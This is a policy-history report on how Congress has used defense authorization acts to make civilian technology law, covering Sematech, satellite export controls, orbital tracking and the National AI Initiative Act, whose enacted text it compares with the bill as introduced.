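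The security argument had a real basis, since weapons depended on chips and the Pentagon had worried for some years about buying them abroad. But Sematech was designed to help commercial factories. Presenting it as defense policy let supporters draw on a large existing research budget and probably made the subsidy more acceptable to a Reagan administration that disliked helping particular industries. Congress used the same route on a much larger scale when it put the CHIPS for America Act into the FY2021 NDAA.

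The FY1988–89 act allowed the department to contribute up to $100 million a year to Sematech, through ARPA, if the member companies matched it. The economists Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that the federal share came to just under half of a budget of roughly $200 million. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with chip sales of $50 million would therefore have paid 2 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion only half a percent. Small companies complained about this, and about having to send their best engineers to Sematech's site in Texas.

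Only American-owned companies could join Sematech. In 1988 it rejected a Japanese company with operations in the United States (Hitachi according to Irwin and Klenow, NEC according to Flamm and Wang). Members could still form joint ventures with foreign partners, and equipment makers could sell abroad what they had developed with Sematech's help.

### Did the subsidy buy more research?

Irwin and Klenow asked whether Sematech led its members to spend more or less on research. Companies tend to underinvest in research that also benefits their rivals, so a consortium might commit them to do more of it. Or it might save them money by letting them share work that each would otherwise have done separately.

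Their model shows how large the saving could be. Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches them. The pool then equals 28 percent of one company's sales. If each dollar in the pool is worth as much to a member as 10 cents of its own research, the member can cut its own research by 2.8 percent of sales and know just as much as before. After its 1 percent contribution, its total spending falls by 1.8 percent of sales.

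Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other companies from 1970 to 1993, using financial data on 71 companies, only six of which were members. They adjusted for each company's usual research spending, its spending the year before, its age and conditions in each year. Membership was associated with a fall in research spending of between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. Applying a middle figure of 1.4 percent to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion gives a reduction of about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were mainly sharing work. They argued that this did not justify a subsidy, since companies that save money by cooperating already have a reason to do it.

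Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. When they counted every company equally, they estimated that research fell by 0.01 percent of sales, compared with the published 1.04 percent. When they gave larger companies more weight, they got 1.53 percent, as published. On $20.7 billion of sales, 1.53 percent is about $317 million, and 0.01 percent is about $2 million. The main finding, the $300 million estimate, therefore depends on giving larger companies more weight. That choice is defensible for measuring an industry's total spending, but the result is much less secure than it first appears.

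They also found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data made the estimates even less precise. They concluded that Sematech probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat".

Their other objection is that Irwin and Klenow, in interpreting such a fall, assume that shared research replaces a company's own research, when it may also make further research worthwhile. Suppose two companies each need to do $60 million of preliminary work and then $20 million of work on their own product, which will earn $70 million. Neither will start alone. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $50 million and makes a profit, so sharing raises total research from nothing to $100 million. Even where sharing only saves companies money, the public may gain more from the research than the companies do, which can justify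 a subsidy.

Federal funding for Sematech ended in fiscal 1996, and its members kept paying, at levels above their earlier private contributions. They evidently thought Sematech was worth its cost. That does not show that they would have founded it without federal help, since keeping a working consortium going is easier than starting one. Within a few years Sematech, which Congress had supported out of fear of foreign suppliers, had reorganized as International Sematech, with five foreign companies among its 13 members.

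### The critical-technologies lists and their institute

Sematech helped one industry, and some members of Congress wanted a way to decide which other technologies deserved support. The FY1989 act had already required the Pentagon to list the technologies most important to future weapons. The FY1990–91 act extended the idea to the civilian economy. It created a panel under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to name, every two years, up to 30 "critical technologies" important to either national security or economic prosperity. Congress created the panel by using the defense bill to amend a civilian statute, the 1976 law that governs the science office.

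The panel's first report, in March 1991, named 22 technologies in fields including materials, computing, biotechnology and energy. The list was so broad that most research agencies could find their own work on it, and it came with no funding.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1991 created the Critical Technologies Institute, a think tank to provide analysis for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its main champion was Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat who led the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on defense industry and technology. Congress's science committees normally oversee the office, but this provision came through Armed Services.

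The first Bush administration was wary of anything that resembled government planning for industry, and it was slow to set up the institute. Within about a year of creating the institute in a defense bill, Congress revised the plan in the next defense act and made NSF, a civilian agency, the sponsor. The RAND Corporation, a research organization with long ties to the Air Force, began running the institute in 1992. Congress renamed it the Science and Technology Policy Institute in a 1998 law about NSF, and it continued after the lists it was originally named after had ended.

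### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The end of the Cold War left many defense contractors with too little work. The FY1993 act included programs to help them, their workers and their towns adjust. In 1993 the Clinton administration combined several of these into the Technology Reinvestment Project, which supported "dual-use" technology, with both military and commercial uses. ARPA led it, together with NSF, NASA and the departments of Commerce, Energy and Transportation. Companies had to pay at least half the cost of their projects. The first competition drew more than 2,000 proposals.

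Supporters argued that the military would get better and cheaper equipment if it could buy from healthy commercial industries. Critics, mostly Republicans, replied that the project was a civilian subsidy taken out of the defense budget when they thought the armed forces lacked money for training and equipment. The military services had little control over which projects won, so few officers had a reason to defend it.

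Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections. In 1995 Congress canceled part of the project's existing funding and then declined to pay for new competitions. The dual-use program that followed gave the military services a larger role in choosing projects and required them to share the cost.

Like Mansfield, the critics were essentially asking whether the work was military enough to deserve military money. Sematech could point to the Defense Science Board's report in answer, and it served one industry with an obvious foreign rival. The Technology Reinvestment Project covered many industries and described its commercial aims openly. Using the defense bill helped the project start, but also left it vulnerable to a change in who controlled defense policy.

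### A computing law that passed alone

Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, introduced versions of the High-Performance Computing Act in 1988, 1989 and 1991. The Senate passed one in 1990, but the House did not. Two Senate committees disagreed about whether NSF or the Department of Energy should lead the planned research network, and they had to negotiate a settlement before the bill could pass. President Bush signed the act in December 1991.

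The act was meant to expand federal research on supercomputers and software, train more people to use them, and build a fast network for research and education. The White House science office coordinated the program. NSF was mainly responsible for connecting universities and libraries, and NASA, the Energy Department, the Commerce Department's standards institute, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education also had roles. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee were the main committees behind the act.

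The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 was not part of a defense bill, but its wording somewhat resembles a defense rider's. Its opening findings connect computing with national security and warn that foreign competitors are challenging the American lead. Such security framing was evidently common in technology bills of the time, whether or not they were part of a defense bill. The act differed more clearly from a defense rider in who ran and oversaw the program, although DARPA was responsible for research on the network's fiber optics, switches and protocols and had the largest budget of any agency in the program's early years.

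### What these histories can show about cause

ARPA reviewed its projects in 1967 and 1968, before section 203 became law, so the section cannot have started the agency's turn toward military applications. It may have made the turn harder to reverse by requiring a written military justification for every project.

The Navy and ARPA applied the same sentence of the law in the same months, but the Navy rejected almost 9 percent of its basic research projects and ARPA rejected none. GAO thought that some of ARPA's projects looked no more military than those the services had dropped, which suggests that the officials applying the rule mattered at least as much as its wording.

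It is harder to say what would have happened without a defense bill. The question has little relevance to the Mansfield Amendment, since a limit on military spending belongs in the law that authorizes the spending, but it matters a great deal for Sematech. Another consortium of the period, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, had 12 member companies and ran entirely on private money, about $60 million to $70 million in 1985, so a privately funded Sematech was possible, though perhaps on a smaller scale. A technology program could also pass on its own, as Gore's act did, but that act mostly supported research agencies and universities, and a direct subsidy to chip companies would have been more controversial.

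The choice of cases also introduces a bias, probably making the defense bill look more consequential than it usually is. Historians write about Sematech and the Mansfield Amendment because people fought over them, but not about riders that produced an unread report. Haigh points out a similar bias in the history of AI, where people from the few elite laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs, so their loss of funding became the story of the whole field.

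## Case histories from space: satellite exports and orbital tracking

In 1958 Congress gave civil space work to a civilian agency through a separate law, an older counterpart to Gore's computing act. Congress later used defense bills to change how companies export satellites and who warns satellite operators about collisions.

### The Space Act of 1958

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Congress turned first to the Pentagon. In February 1958, it used a military construction authorization to let the Secretary of Defense run, for one year, any space project the President designated. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), created only days earlier, used this authority to begin the country's first lunar probes.

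President Eisenhower wanted civilians to run the civil program, and in April he sent a bill for a new agency to Congress, where each chamber had already set up a special committee on space. He signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act in July. NASA opened in October and took over ARPA's lunar probes. The act left the Defense Department in charge of activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations and national defense. The President settles disputes over which agency is responsible for an activity.

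The separation was never complete. The Army kept Wernher von Braun's rocket team until 1960, and NASA's first astronauts flew on modified military missiles. But each chamber soon had a permanent space committee outside its Armed Services Committee, and the division of responsibility is still law 68 years later.

Few technologies have had a stronger security argument than space did after Sputnik, yet Congress chose a civilian agency. A foreign threat evidently doesn't force Congress to address a subject through defense law. The comparison with today is limited, however, because the modern annual defense bill did not yet exist, and a space bill in 1958 could get months of attention that few technology bills get now.

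### Why Congress moved satellites to the munitions list

American satellite exports fall under one of two licensing systems. The State Department licenses weapons on its U.S. Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods under looser rules. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial communications satellites from State to Commerce, which did not require a new law.

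In February of that year, before the move took effect, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built Intelsat satellite crashed after liftoff. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation and suggested other possible causes. They had no license to give this help, and the Defense Department later concluded that they had very likely led China to the real fault. Rockets that launch satellites share much of their technology with long-range missiles, so when the story became public in 1998, the House set up a select committee to investigate, led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican.

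Congress acted on the allegations while the Cox committee was still conducting its inquiry. Clinton signed the FY1999 NDAA, which ordered the transfer back to the State Department, in October 1998, and the committee did not finish its report until January 1999. Accounts of the episode nevertheless often treat the report as the cause. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a government survey of the space industry, attributes the transfer to it.

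The best-known incident was also weak evidence against the Commerce Department. It happened before Clinton's transfer, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. Hughes's investigation of a 1995 launch failure was a better example for critics. Commerce already licensed some satellites by then, and one of its officials had cleared Hughes to share its findings with China without the official consulting the State Department or the Pentagon.

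Congress opened the satellite provisions of the FY1999 act, Public Law 105-261, with the view that "United States business interests must not be placed above United States national security interests". Section 1513 moved all satellites and related items on Commerce's list to the munitions list from March 15, 1999. Section 1514 required the Secretary of Defense to approve a plan to protect technology before each export and to monitor every aspect of a foreign launch, with the exporter paying for the monitors. The act exempted launches by NATO members and other major allies from section 1514, but not from section 1513. A company sending a satellite to France for launch on a European rocket therefore avoided the mandatory monitors but still needed a State Department license.

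Clinton signed the bill despite disliking these provisions. In a statement printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1998), he promised to "minimize the potential damage" and to have agencies follow the timelines for dual-use goods where appropriate. Including the provisions in a defense bill probably made them harder for him to refuse, since a veto would have blocked the rest of the act as well. But a separate bill might also have passed, because the House had supported limits on satellite exports by wide margins that May.

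### What a license required

After 1999, an American company that wanted to sell a satellite to an operator in France first had to register with the State Department and pay a fee. It then needed a Technical Assistance Agreement before it could discuss technical details or prepare a proper bid. The average approval time for these agreements rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. If the Pentagon required monitors at a meeting overseas, the company had to request them 45 days ahead. One large manufacturer put the monitoring costs for an international program at more than $300,000.

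The company then applied for an export license, which required a purchase order. For sales above a certain price, the State Department also had to notify Congress, and companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that this added two to nine months. Notification required a signed contract, but some foreign customers refused to sign until Congress had completed the process.

Commerce licensing was faster before 1999, and it is considerably simpler now. A company can apply without a fee or a purchase order, and a license normally lasts four years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). The bureau, which runs Commerce's export controls, can also let companies export many items to NATO members and close allies without an individual license.

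The State Department denied only about 1 percent of the applications in the 2007 survey, which covered 2003 to 2006. Companies nevertheless reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those years, mainly because approval took so long. That is about a sixth of the roughly $13.6 billion in foreign sales they did make.

Compliance cost the industry an average of $49 million a year, or between 1 and 2 percent of its foreign sales. In 2006 it cost the main contractors 1.1 percent of their foreign sales and the small suppliers of parts and materials 7.7 percent. Some suppliers gave up exporting. In the bureau's later survey, a company said it had refused to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite parts. The customer had told the company that the magnets were not controlled, but the company found the rules too hard to interpret and would not take the risk.

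These figures come from companies that wanted looser rules, and a company can't really know whether a customer would otherwise have bought from it. There is also less independent evidence than the number of reports suggests. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008), an influential report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used a survey of more than 200 companies, apparently the same survey of 202 companies that the Air Force laboratory used. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences also repeated that survey's $49 million figure.

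The bureau's own survey was much larger, with 3,780 organizations responding. They estimated losing between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, less than the smaller group had reported for 2003 to 2006. Their foreign sales rose from $4.6 billion to $6.8 billion over the same four years, according to slides by Chris Nelson of the Commerce Department. Respondents' top ten concerns included "government regulatory burden" but not export controls, though larger companies worried about export controls more. The losses may have been smaller because companies had stopped trying. In the survey, 336 organizations said they avoided exporting anything subject to ITAR, and a company doesn't count a sale it never pursued as lost.

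### Did the law cause the American decline?

The argument against the law relied heavily on market share. The Air Force laboratory compared the years before the transfer with a transition period and a later one, using three measures:

| American share of | Before the transfer | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from building satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
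| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

All three measures fell, but from very different starting points. The Space Review, an online magazine, puts the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing before 1999 at 83 percent, which is close to the second measure. Combining that figure with the 42 percent from the first measure gives a drop of about half, which none of the measures shows.

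The telecommunications slump of the early 2000s explains part of the decline. In the late 1990s American companies had built large groups of low-orbit satellites, including Iridium and Globalstar, which raised the American share while the launches lasted. Satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator, are a better test because companies in several countries competed to build them. Among these satellites, the American share fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19. The world launched roughly 20 of them a year, so a 10-point drop is about two satellites a year.

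A shrinking market does not explain the rest well. World revenue from building satellites averaged about $10.4 billion a year before the transfer and $10.2 billion from 2002 to 2006, while American revenue dropped from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. But these totals include government satellites, so they could hide a deeper slump in commercial orders.

The timing also looks odd if the law was the main cause. The laboratory's yearly revenue figures imply an American share of 63 percent in 1999, 40 percent in 2001 and 42 percent in 2006, so nearly all the fall came within two years of the transfer. The laboratory notes that several years pass between the decision to buy a satellite and its launch, so many satellites companies worked on in 2001 would have had buyers before the rules changed.

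American rockets were on the munitions list the whole time, so the 1999 transfer did not change their status. Their share of the international commercial market still fell from 40 percent in 1996–2000 to 20 percent in 2002–2006. The laboratory attributes this mainly to cheaper competitors and the end of the low-orbit launches. The causes of this decline could also have hurt American satellites.

European competition is harder to separate from the law, because the law encouraged some of it. European governments had supported their own space companies for decades, and "buy European" policies were the explanation American companies most often wrote in when surveyed about foreign competition. But European manufacturers also advertised products as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts subject to State Department rules. One star tracker, a sensor that satellites use to find their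 orientation, was redesigned with French components in place of American ones so that it would be ITAR-free.

The law probably cost American companies some sales and hurt small parts suppliers most. The larger estimates are much less convincing. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated in a statement published by Space War that manufacturers had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009. If American companies had kept a 63 percent share from 1999 to 2006, they would have earned about $14 billion more. A figure like the association's is hard to reach without blaming the law for nearly the whole decline in their share.

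The results for security were mixed as well. The new controls largely ended launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. But China found other customers and launched 15 commercial satellites between 2002 and 2008, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. China's potential customers included European companies that built satellites without American parts.

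### Fifteen years to reverse it

Bills to return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department failed in 2000 and 2001. A narrower provision in a 2004 foreign relations bill, which would have let companies send marketing information to close allies without a license, also failed.

Congress eventually reversed the change through another defense authorization bill. The FY2010 NDAA required the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of removing satellites from the munitions list. They delivered the final report in April 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The FY2013 NDAA then restored the President's power to decide which satellites belonged on the list. Officials kept an item there if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military advantage and almost nobody else made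 it. Most of the new rules took effect in November 2014, more than 15 years after the original transfer.

Exporters still need Commerce's permission to send the transferred items to many destinations, and the FY2013 act requires the government to refuse exports of them to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The Aerospace Industries Association (2017) was still asking for updated export rules three years after the transfer. We can't tell from the market after 2014 how much the old rules had cost, because SpaceX soon began building thousands of its own satellites and demand for large geostationary ones fell.

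Clinton had made the 1996 transfer on his own, and a later president could have changed it the same way. Once Congress wrote the opposite policy into law, presidents needed Congress to change it. A stand-alone law would have had the same effect, as would any statutory limits on AI chip sales. The defense bill mattered more for the repeal than for the original law. Three repeal attempts outside the defense bill failed, and the one that succeeded was a rider to it, although by then the Pentagon's own assessment also supported repeal.

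### Tracking satellites for everyone

The U.S. military keeps the most complete public catalog of objects in orbit. It built its radars and telescopes mainly to watch for missiles and hostile satellites, but civilian operators need the same information to avoid collisions.

Until the mid-2000s, NASA ran a website that passed much of the military's orbital data to the public. Section 913 of the FY2004 NDAA created a three-year pilot program that let the Defense Department provide tracking services directly to companies and foreign governments and charge for them. A military website replaced NASA's, and later defense acts extended the pilot. After a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working Iridium satellite, the military started checking all active satellites for possible collisions. Eight months after the collision, the FY2010 act made the pilot's authority permanent.

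Congress had thus put a mostly civilian service in the Pentagon, through a pilot program in a defense bill that few people outside the industry noticed. As the number of commercial satellites grew, the Pentagon came to regret the arrangement. It wanted a civil agency to serve non-military operators so that it could concentrate on its own mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriators Retain Funding for NOAA's TraCSS Space Traffic System*. In June 2018, President Trump's Space Policy Directive-3 assigned the job to the Commerce Department.

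The directive came with no money, and Commerce took six years to begin testing its Traffic Coordination System for Space, or TraCSS. In late 2024 the military announced that it would transfer its public safety services in phases. The second Trump administration then proposed to cancel TraCSS, which the first had ordered. It requested $10 million for the Office of Space Commerce in fiscal year 2026, down from about $65 million, with nothing for TraCSS. Officials argued that the program was late and that private companies could do the work.

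Industry groups, including the Aerospace Industries Association, asked Congress to keep the full amount (Breaking Defense, 2025). Appropriators in both chambers restored most of it, and the final spending law provided $52.5 million. The administration then asked for only $11 million for fiscal year 2027. In its budget documents, the Commerce Department proposed to halt work on TraCSS while officials designed a new structure that might include user fees (ISS Tracker, *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*). The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House subcommittee that work would continue (FedScoop, *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*). A House spending bill would again restore the funding.

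The system works. By October 2026 it had 87 pilot organizations with more than 11,380 satellites between them, plus accounts for 12 foreign governments, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). An industry source told FedScoop that it was essentially operational. But Commerce had planned to have the first full version running in January, and in August the system was still a pilot because of the uncertain budget, Jewett (2026) reported in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*.

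The argument that private companies can replace TraCSS, the government's civil tracking system, became somewhat stronger in January, when SpaceX announced Stargaze, a free tracking service that uses the star trackers on its Starlink satellites. Experts told Breaking Defense (2026) that Stargaze covers only the lower part of low orbit. Richard DalBello, who ran the Office of Space Commerce under President Biden, welcomed the service but said that a civil system was still necessary. He oversaw the creation of TraCSS and so has an interest in the matter, but the gap in coverage supports his view. SpaceX is also an awkward choice to decide how all operators avoid collisions, because it owns thousands of the satellites involved.

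Commerce's role depends on a presidential directive and yearly appropriations, which makes it much easier to undo than the satellite export rules were. The administration has already removed the directive's requirement that the safety information be free. The Pentagon still has the permanent authority Congress gave it in the FY2010 act. If TraCSS closed, the work would probably go back to the military, which has been trying to give it up since at least 2018.

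### The Space Force as a customer

The FY2020 NDAA created the Space Force, mostly out of the Air Force's existing space command. Press accounts at the time said Democrats agreed to the new service in exchange for paid parental leave for federal employees, one of the additions that Thornberry later complained about. The act did not change NASA's civil mission or Commerce's role in orbital tracking. Congress would have to pass another law to abolish the service.

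The Pentagon has influenced civil and commercial space policy mainly through what it buys and which companies it works with. Armed Services committees have encouraged this. According to GAO, the Senate committee complained in its report on the FY2023 bill that the Pentagon was slow to buy commercial space data. In October 2026 the Space Force chose six commercial tracking companies for a reserve it can call on for extra capacity in a crisis (Albon 2026, *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*).

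The Pentagon can also offer these companies far more money than Commerce can. In November its Office of Strategic Capital conditionally committed to lend $150 million to LeoLabs, a radar tracking company, as Newsroom America (2026) reported. That is nearly three times the annual budget of the Office of Space Commerce, although LeoLabs would have to pay it back.

SpaceX has agreed to exchange Stargaze observations for access to a detailed military catalog, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026). A Space Force official said the company could use the military data in its own operations but not for commercial benefit. Competitors worry that the data will improve Stargaze anyway, though they have no evidence that it has.

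The Commerce Department depends on the military for data too. Under one contract, LeoLabs supplies its catalog to both the Office of Space Commerce and a Space Force tracking unit through a data library that the Space Force runs.

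## Comparing the texts of civilian AI laws enacted through defense bills

Congress put much of the federal law on civilian AI into the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2019, 2021 and 2023. Two measures in those acts, the National AI Initiative Act and the Advancing American AI Act, also exist as separate bills, so readers can compare the versions to see what changed before enactment.

### The Pentagon's definition of AI

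The FY2019 NDAA, which President Trump signed in August 2018, has two main sections on AI. Section 238, which is about the military, required the Secretary of Defense to prepare a strategic plan for AI and, within a year, to name a senior official to coordinate the Pentagon's work on it. *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, linked both sections to concerns about ethics, partnerships with companies and competition with China.

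Subsection (g) of section 238 defines artificial intelligence. Stanford Law School counts five definitions in it, and a system that fits any one of them qualifies:

1. A system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from data.
2. A system that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication.
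3. A system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks.
4. A set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
5. A system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals.

The third and fifth parts of the definition resemble a scheme in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which sorts approaches to AI by whether a system thinks or acts, and whether it does so like a human or rationally. The combined definition is very broad. A spam filter fits at least two parts of it, and an old aircraft autopilot that doesn't learn could fit the first.

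Congress wrote this definition for one section about the Pentagon, but the Advancing American AI Act applies it to civilian agencies. The White House budget office has also used it in its rules for how those agencies use AI. Other drafters have borrowed from the Act in turn. For example, an amendment that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, filed in the House in August 2025 takes a definition from it.

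The National AI Initiative Act defines AI differently, in terms close to those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its own version in 2023 to cover systems whose objectives nobody states explicitly. A current Senate bill uses the Initiative Act's definition. Federal law's two main definitions of AI both came from defense bills.

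In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed rewriting parts of section 238 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The amendment would put the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in charge of the department's AI activities. If Congress also changed the section's definition of AI, agencies and courts would have to work out whether the civilian laws that cite it had changed too. This problem would come from using defense bills, but it has little to do with security framing. The definition does not mention weapons or foreign rivals, and drafters probably copy it because it is already law.

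### The National Security Commission on AI

The other AI section of the FY2019 act, section 1051, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its job was to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its "national security and defense needs", but the subjects it had to review included economic competitiveness, research spending, education and ethics. The commission had six months to report, according to *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Its members first met in March 2019, after that deadline. Congress later extended the deadline, and the commission published its final report in March 2021.

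The commission had 15 members. The Secretary of Defense appointed two and the Secretary of Commerce one. The senior Democrat and senior Republican on each of six congressional committees appointed the rest: the two Armed Services committees, the two intelligence committees, Senate Commerce, and House Energy and Commerce. The House Science Committee appointed nobody. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission met in private until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings applied to it.

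Congress weakened some of the commission's recommendations in the FY2021 bill. The commission wanted the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. CSET's *Congress Advances Plethora of S&T Provisions in NDAA*, written before the two chambers negotiated, notes that the House put the center under the Deputy Secretary instead, while the Senate left it under the chief information officer and asked for more study. The final act followed the House. The House and Senate bills both adopted a recommendation to give university scientists and students part-time or temporary research jobs at defense laboratories, starting with ten positions, five of them in AI.

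These recommendations concerned the Pentagon's staff and offices. The commission influenced civilian agencies most clearly through the FY2023 act, in which Congress told the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices for responsible AI when writing guidance for those agencies.

### How the AI Initiative Act entered the FY2021 bill

The National AI Initiative Act began in a civilian committee. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced it as H.R. 6216 in March 2020. On July 1 Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who sat on both the Science and Armed Services committees, offered a version of it as an amendment in the Armed Services markup. The amendment was part of an en bloc package that also included items on support for special forces families and on women's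 roles in violent extremism (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020).

By July 20 the act was Division E of the House's defense bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2020) describes the bill as having "four divisions" but lists five, possibly because the drafters were in a hurry. The House had added a second civilian measure, a task force on computing resources for AI researchers. It came from a bill that Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had introduced in June.

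In the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage of AI Initiative* (2020), Johnson and Lucas called the act one of the year's "signature achievements of our Committee and the Congress", even though it was enacted through a defense bill.

### H.R. 6216 and Division E compared

The table compares the bill Johnson introduced, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), with the enacted version, most of which appears in the United States Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory.

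| Subject | H.R. 6216 (March 2020) | Division E (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Nine | None |
| Purposes in both | U.S. leadership in AI research; leading the world in trustworthy AI; preparing the workforce | Same |
| Purpose in only one | Maximize AI's benefits "for all American people" | Coordinate civilian, military and intelligence work on AI |
| Coordinating office | White House science office | Same |
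| Interagency committee | 18 named agencies, plus others as needed | Agencies that agree with the White House science office to join |
| That committee's annual report | Goes to 2 committees of Congress | Goes to 15 |
| Advisory committee | Energy Department appoints it | Commerce Department appoints it |
| NIST risk framework | Voluntary, due in two years, covers risks "to" AI systems | Voluntary, due in two years, covers risks "from" AI systems |
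| NIST research on AI standards and safety | "Shall" support it | "May" support it |
| Ethics statements in grant proposals | Required | Report on options for requiring them |
| Computing for researchers | Study by the Government Accountability Office | Task force to plan a national resource |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

The basic design stayed the same. The White House science office still coordinates the program, and NIST, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Energy Department still do most of the work. The sums authorized for those three agencies are also identical.

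Many of the changes weakened duties. H.R. 6216 would have required applicants for AI research grants from NSF or the Energy Department to submit a statement on foreseeable risks to society, which officials would have considered when choosing projects. The enacted version calls only for a report on options from each agency. Negotiators also removed a requirement that the interagency committee assess each year how well agencies were carrying out the strategic plan. Unlike the bill, the act doesn't name the agencies on the committee, so an agency can decline to join.

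The change from "shall" to "may" made optional NIST's research on safety, auditing methods and resistance to attack. But NIST also gained a short list of mandatory missions, including supporting standards for testing AI for bias. NSF's section lost a long list of possible research topics, including methods for controlling AI systems and forecasts of their future capabilities. The Energy Department's section kept its own list, which includes "safety and robustness". The cuts look more like the work of agencies and committees that wanted fewer obligations, since anyone who wanted to militarize the act had no obvious reason to make them.

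For NIST's risk framework, H.R. 6216 called for ways of "mitigating risks to" AI systems, which would most naturally mean protecting a system from damage or tampering. The United States Code now calls for "mitigating risks from" them, such as harm to a hospital patient from a faulty diagnosis. The enacted wording is better for AI safety. Congress also added interpretability, or how well people can understand what a system's output means, to the qualities that the framework must define. The framework is voluntary in both versions, and neither lets NIST use it to require particular products.

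The advisory committee changed the most. The number of subjects it must advise on rose from nine in H.R. 6216 to 13 in Division E, with additions including job losses and legal responsibility for violations by an AI system. Both versions also call for advice on progress toward artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. This was an unusual subject for a statute in 2020. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General, among others, in setting up the committee. Division E also added civil rights and disability rights groups to the kinds of organizations from which the Secretary should draw members. A new subcommittee advises the President on AI in law enforcement, including bias and limits on facial recognition.

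The task force on computing had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations, with the heads of NSF and the White House science office as co-chairs. It had to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared system to give researchers and students computing power and data. It had to consult civil rights groups and NIST as well as the Pentagon and the intelligence director. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*, published by Stanford HAI, which helped shape the measure, describes it as a provision "to make world class computational resources" publicly available. That overstates the measure, since the act requires only a plan and a feasibility assessment.

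### Did the defense bill impose a security framing?

Division E shows little sign that putting a civilian measure into a defense bill forces a security framing on it. Such a framing would most likely appear in the findings, where sponsors usually explain why a law is needed, but negotiators deleted all nine findings and wrote no new ones. Neither H.R. 6216 nor the codified version of Division E mentions China. The phrase "national security" appears twice in H.R. 6216, and one of those uses survives in Division E. The only new uses are in a section creating an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the civilian weather and ocean agency, which may withhold data or models to protect national security.

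Civilian bills from the year before had stronger security language. In April 2019 Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) to speed up AI research "for the economic and national security of the United States". The next month Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2019) with the same phrase. The bills went to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Lipinski then cosponsored H.R. 6216, whose title does not include the phrase.

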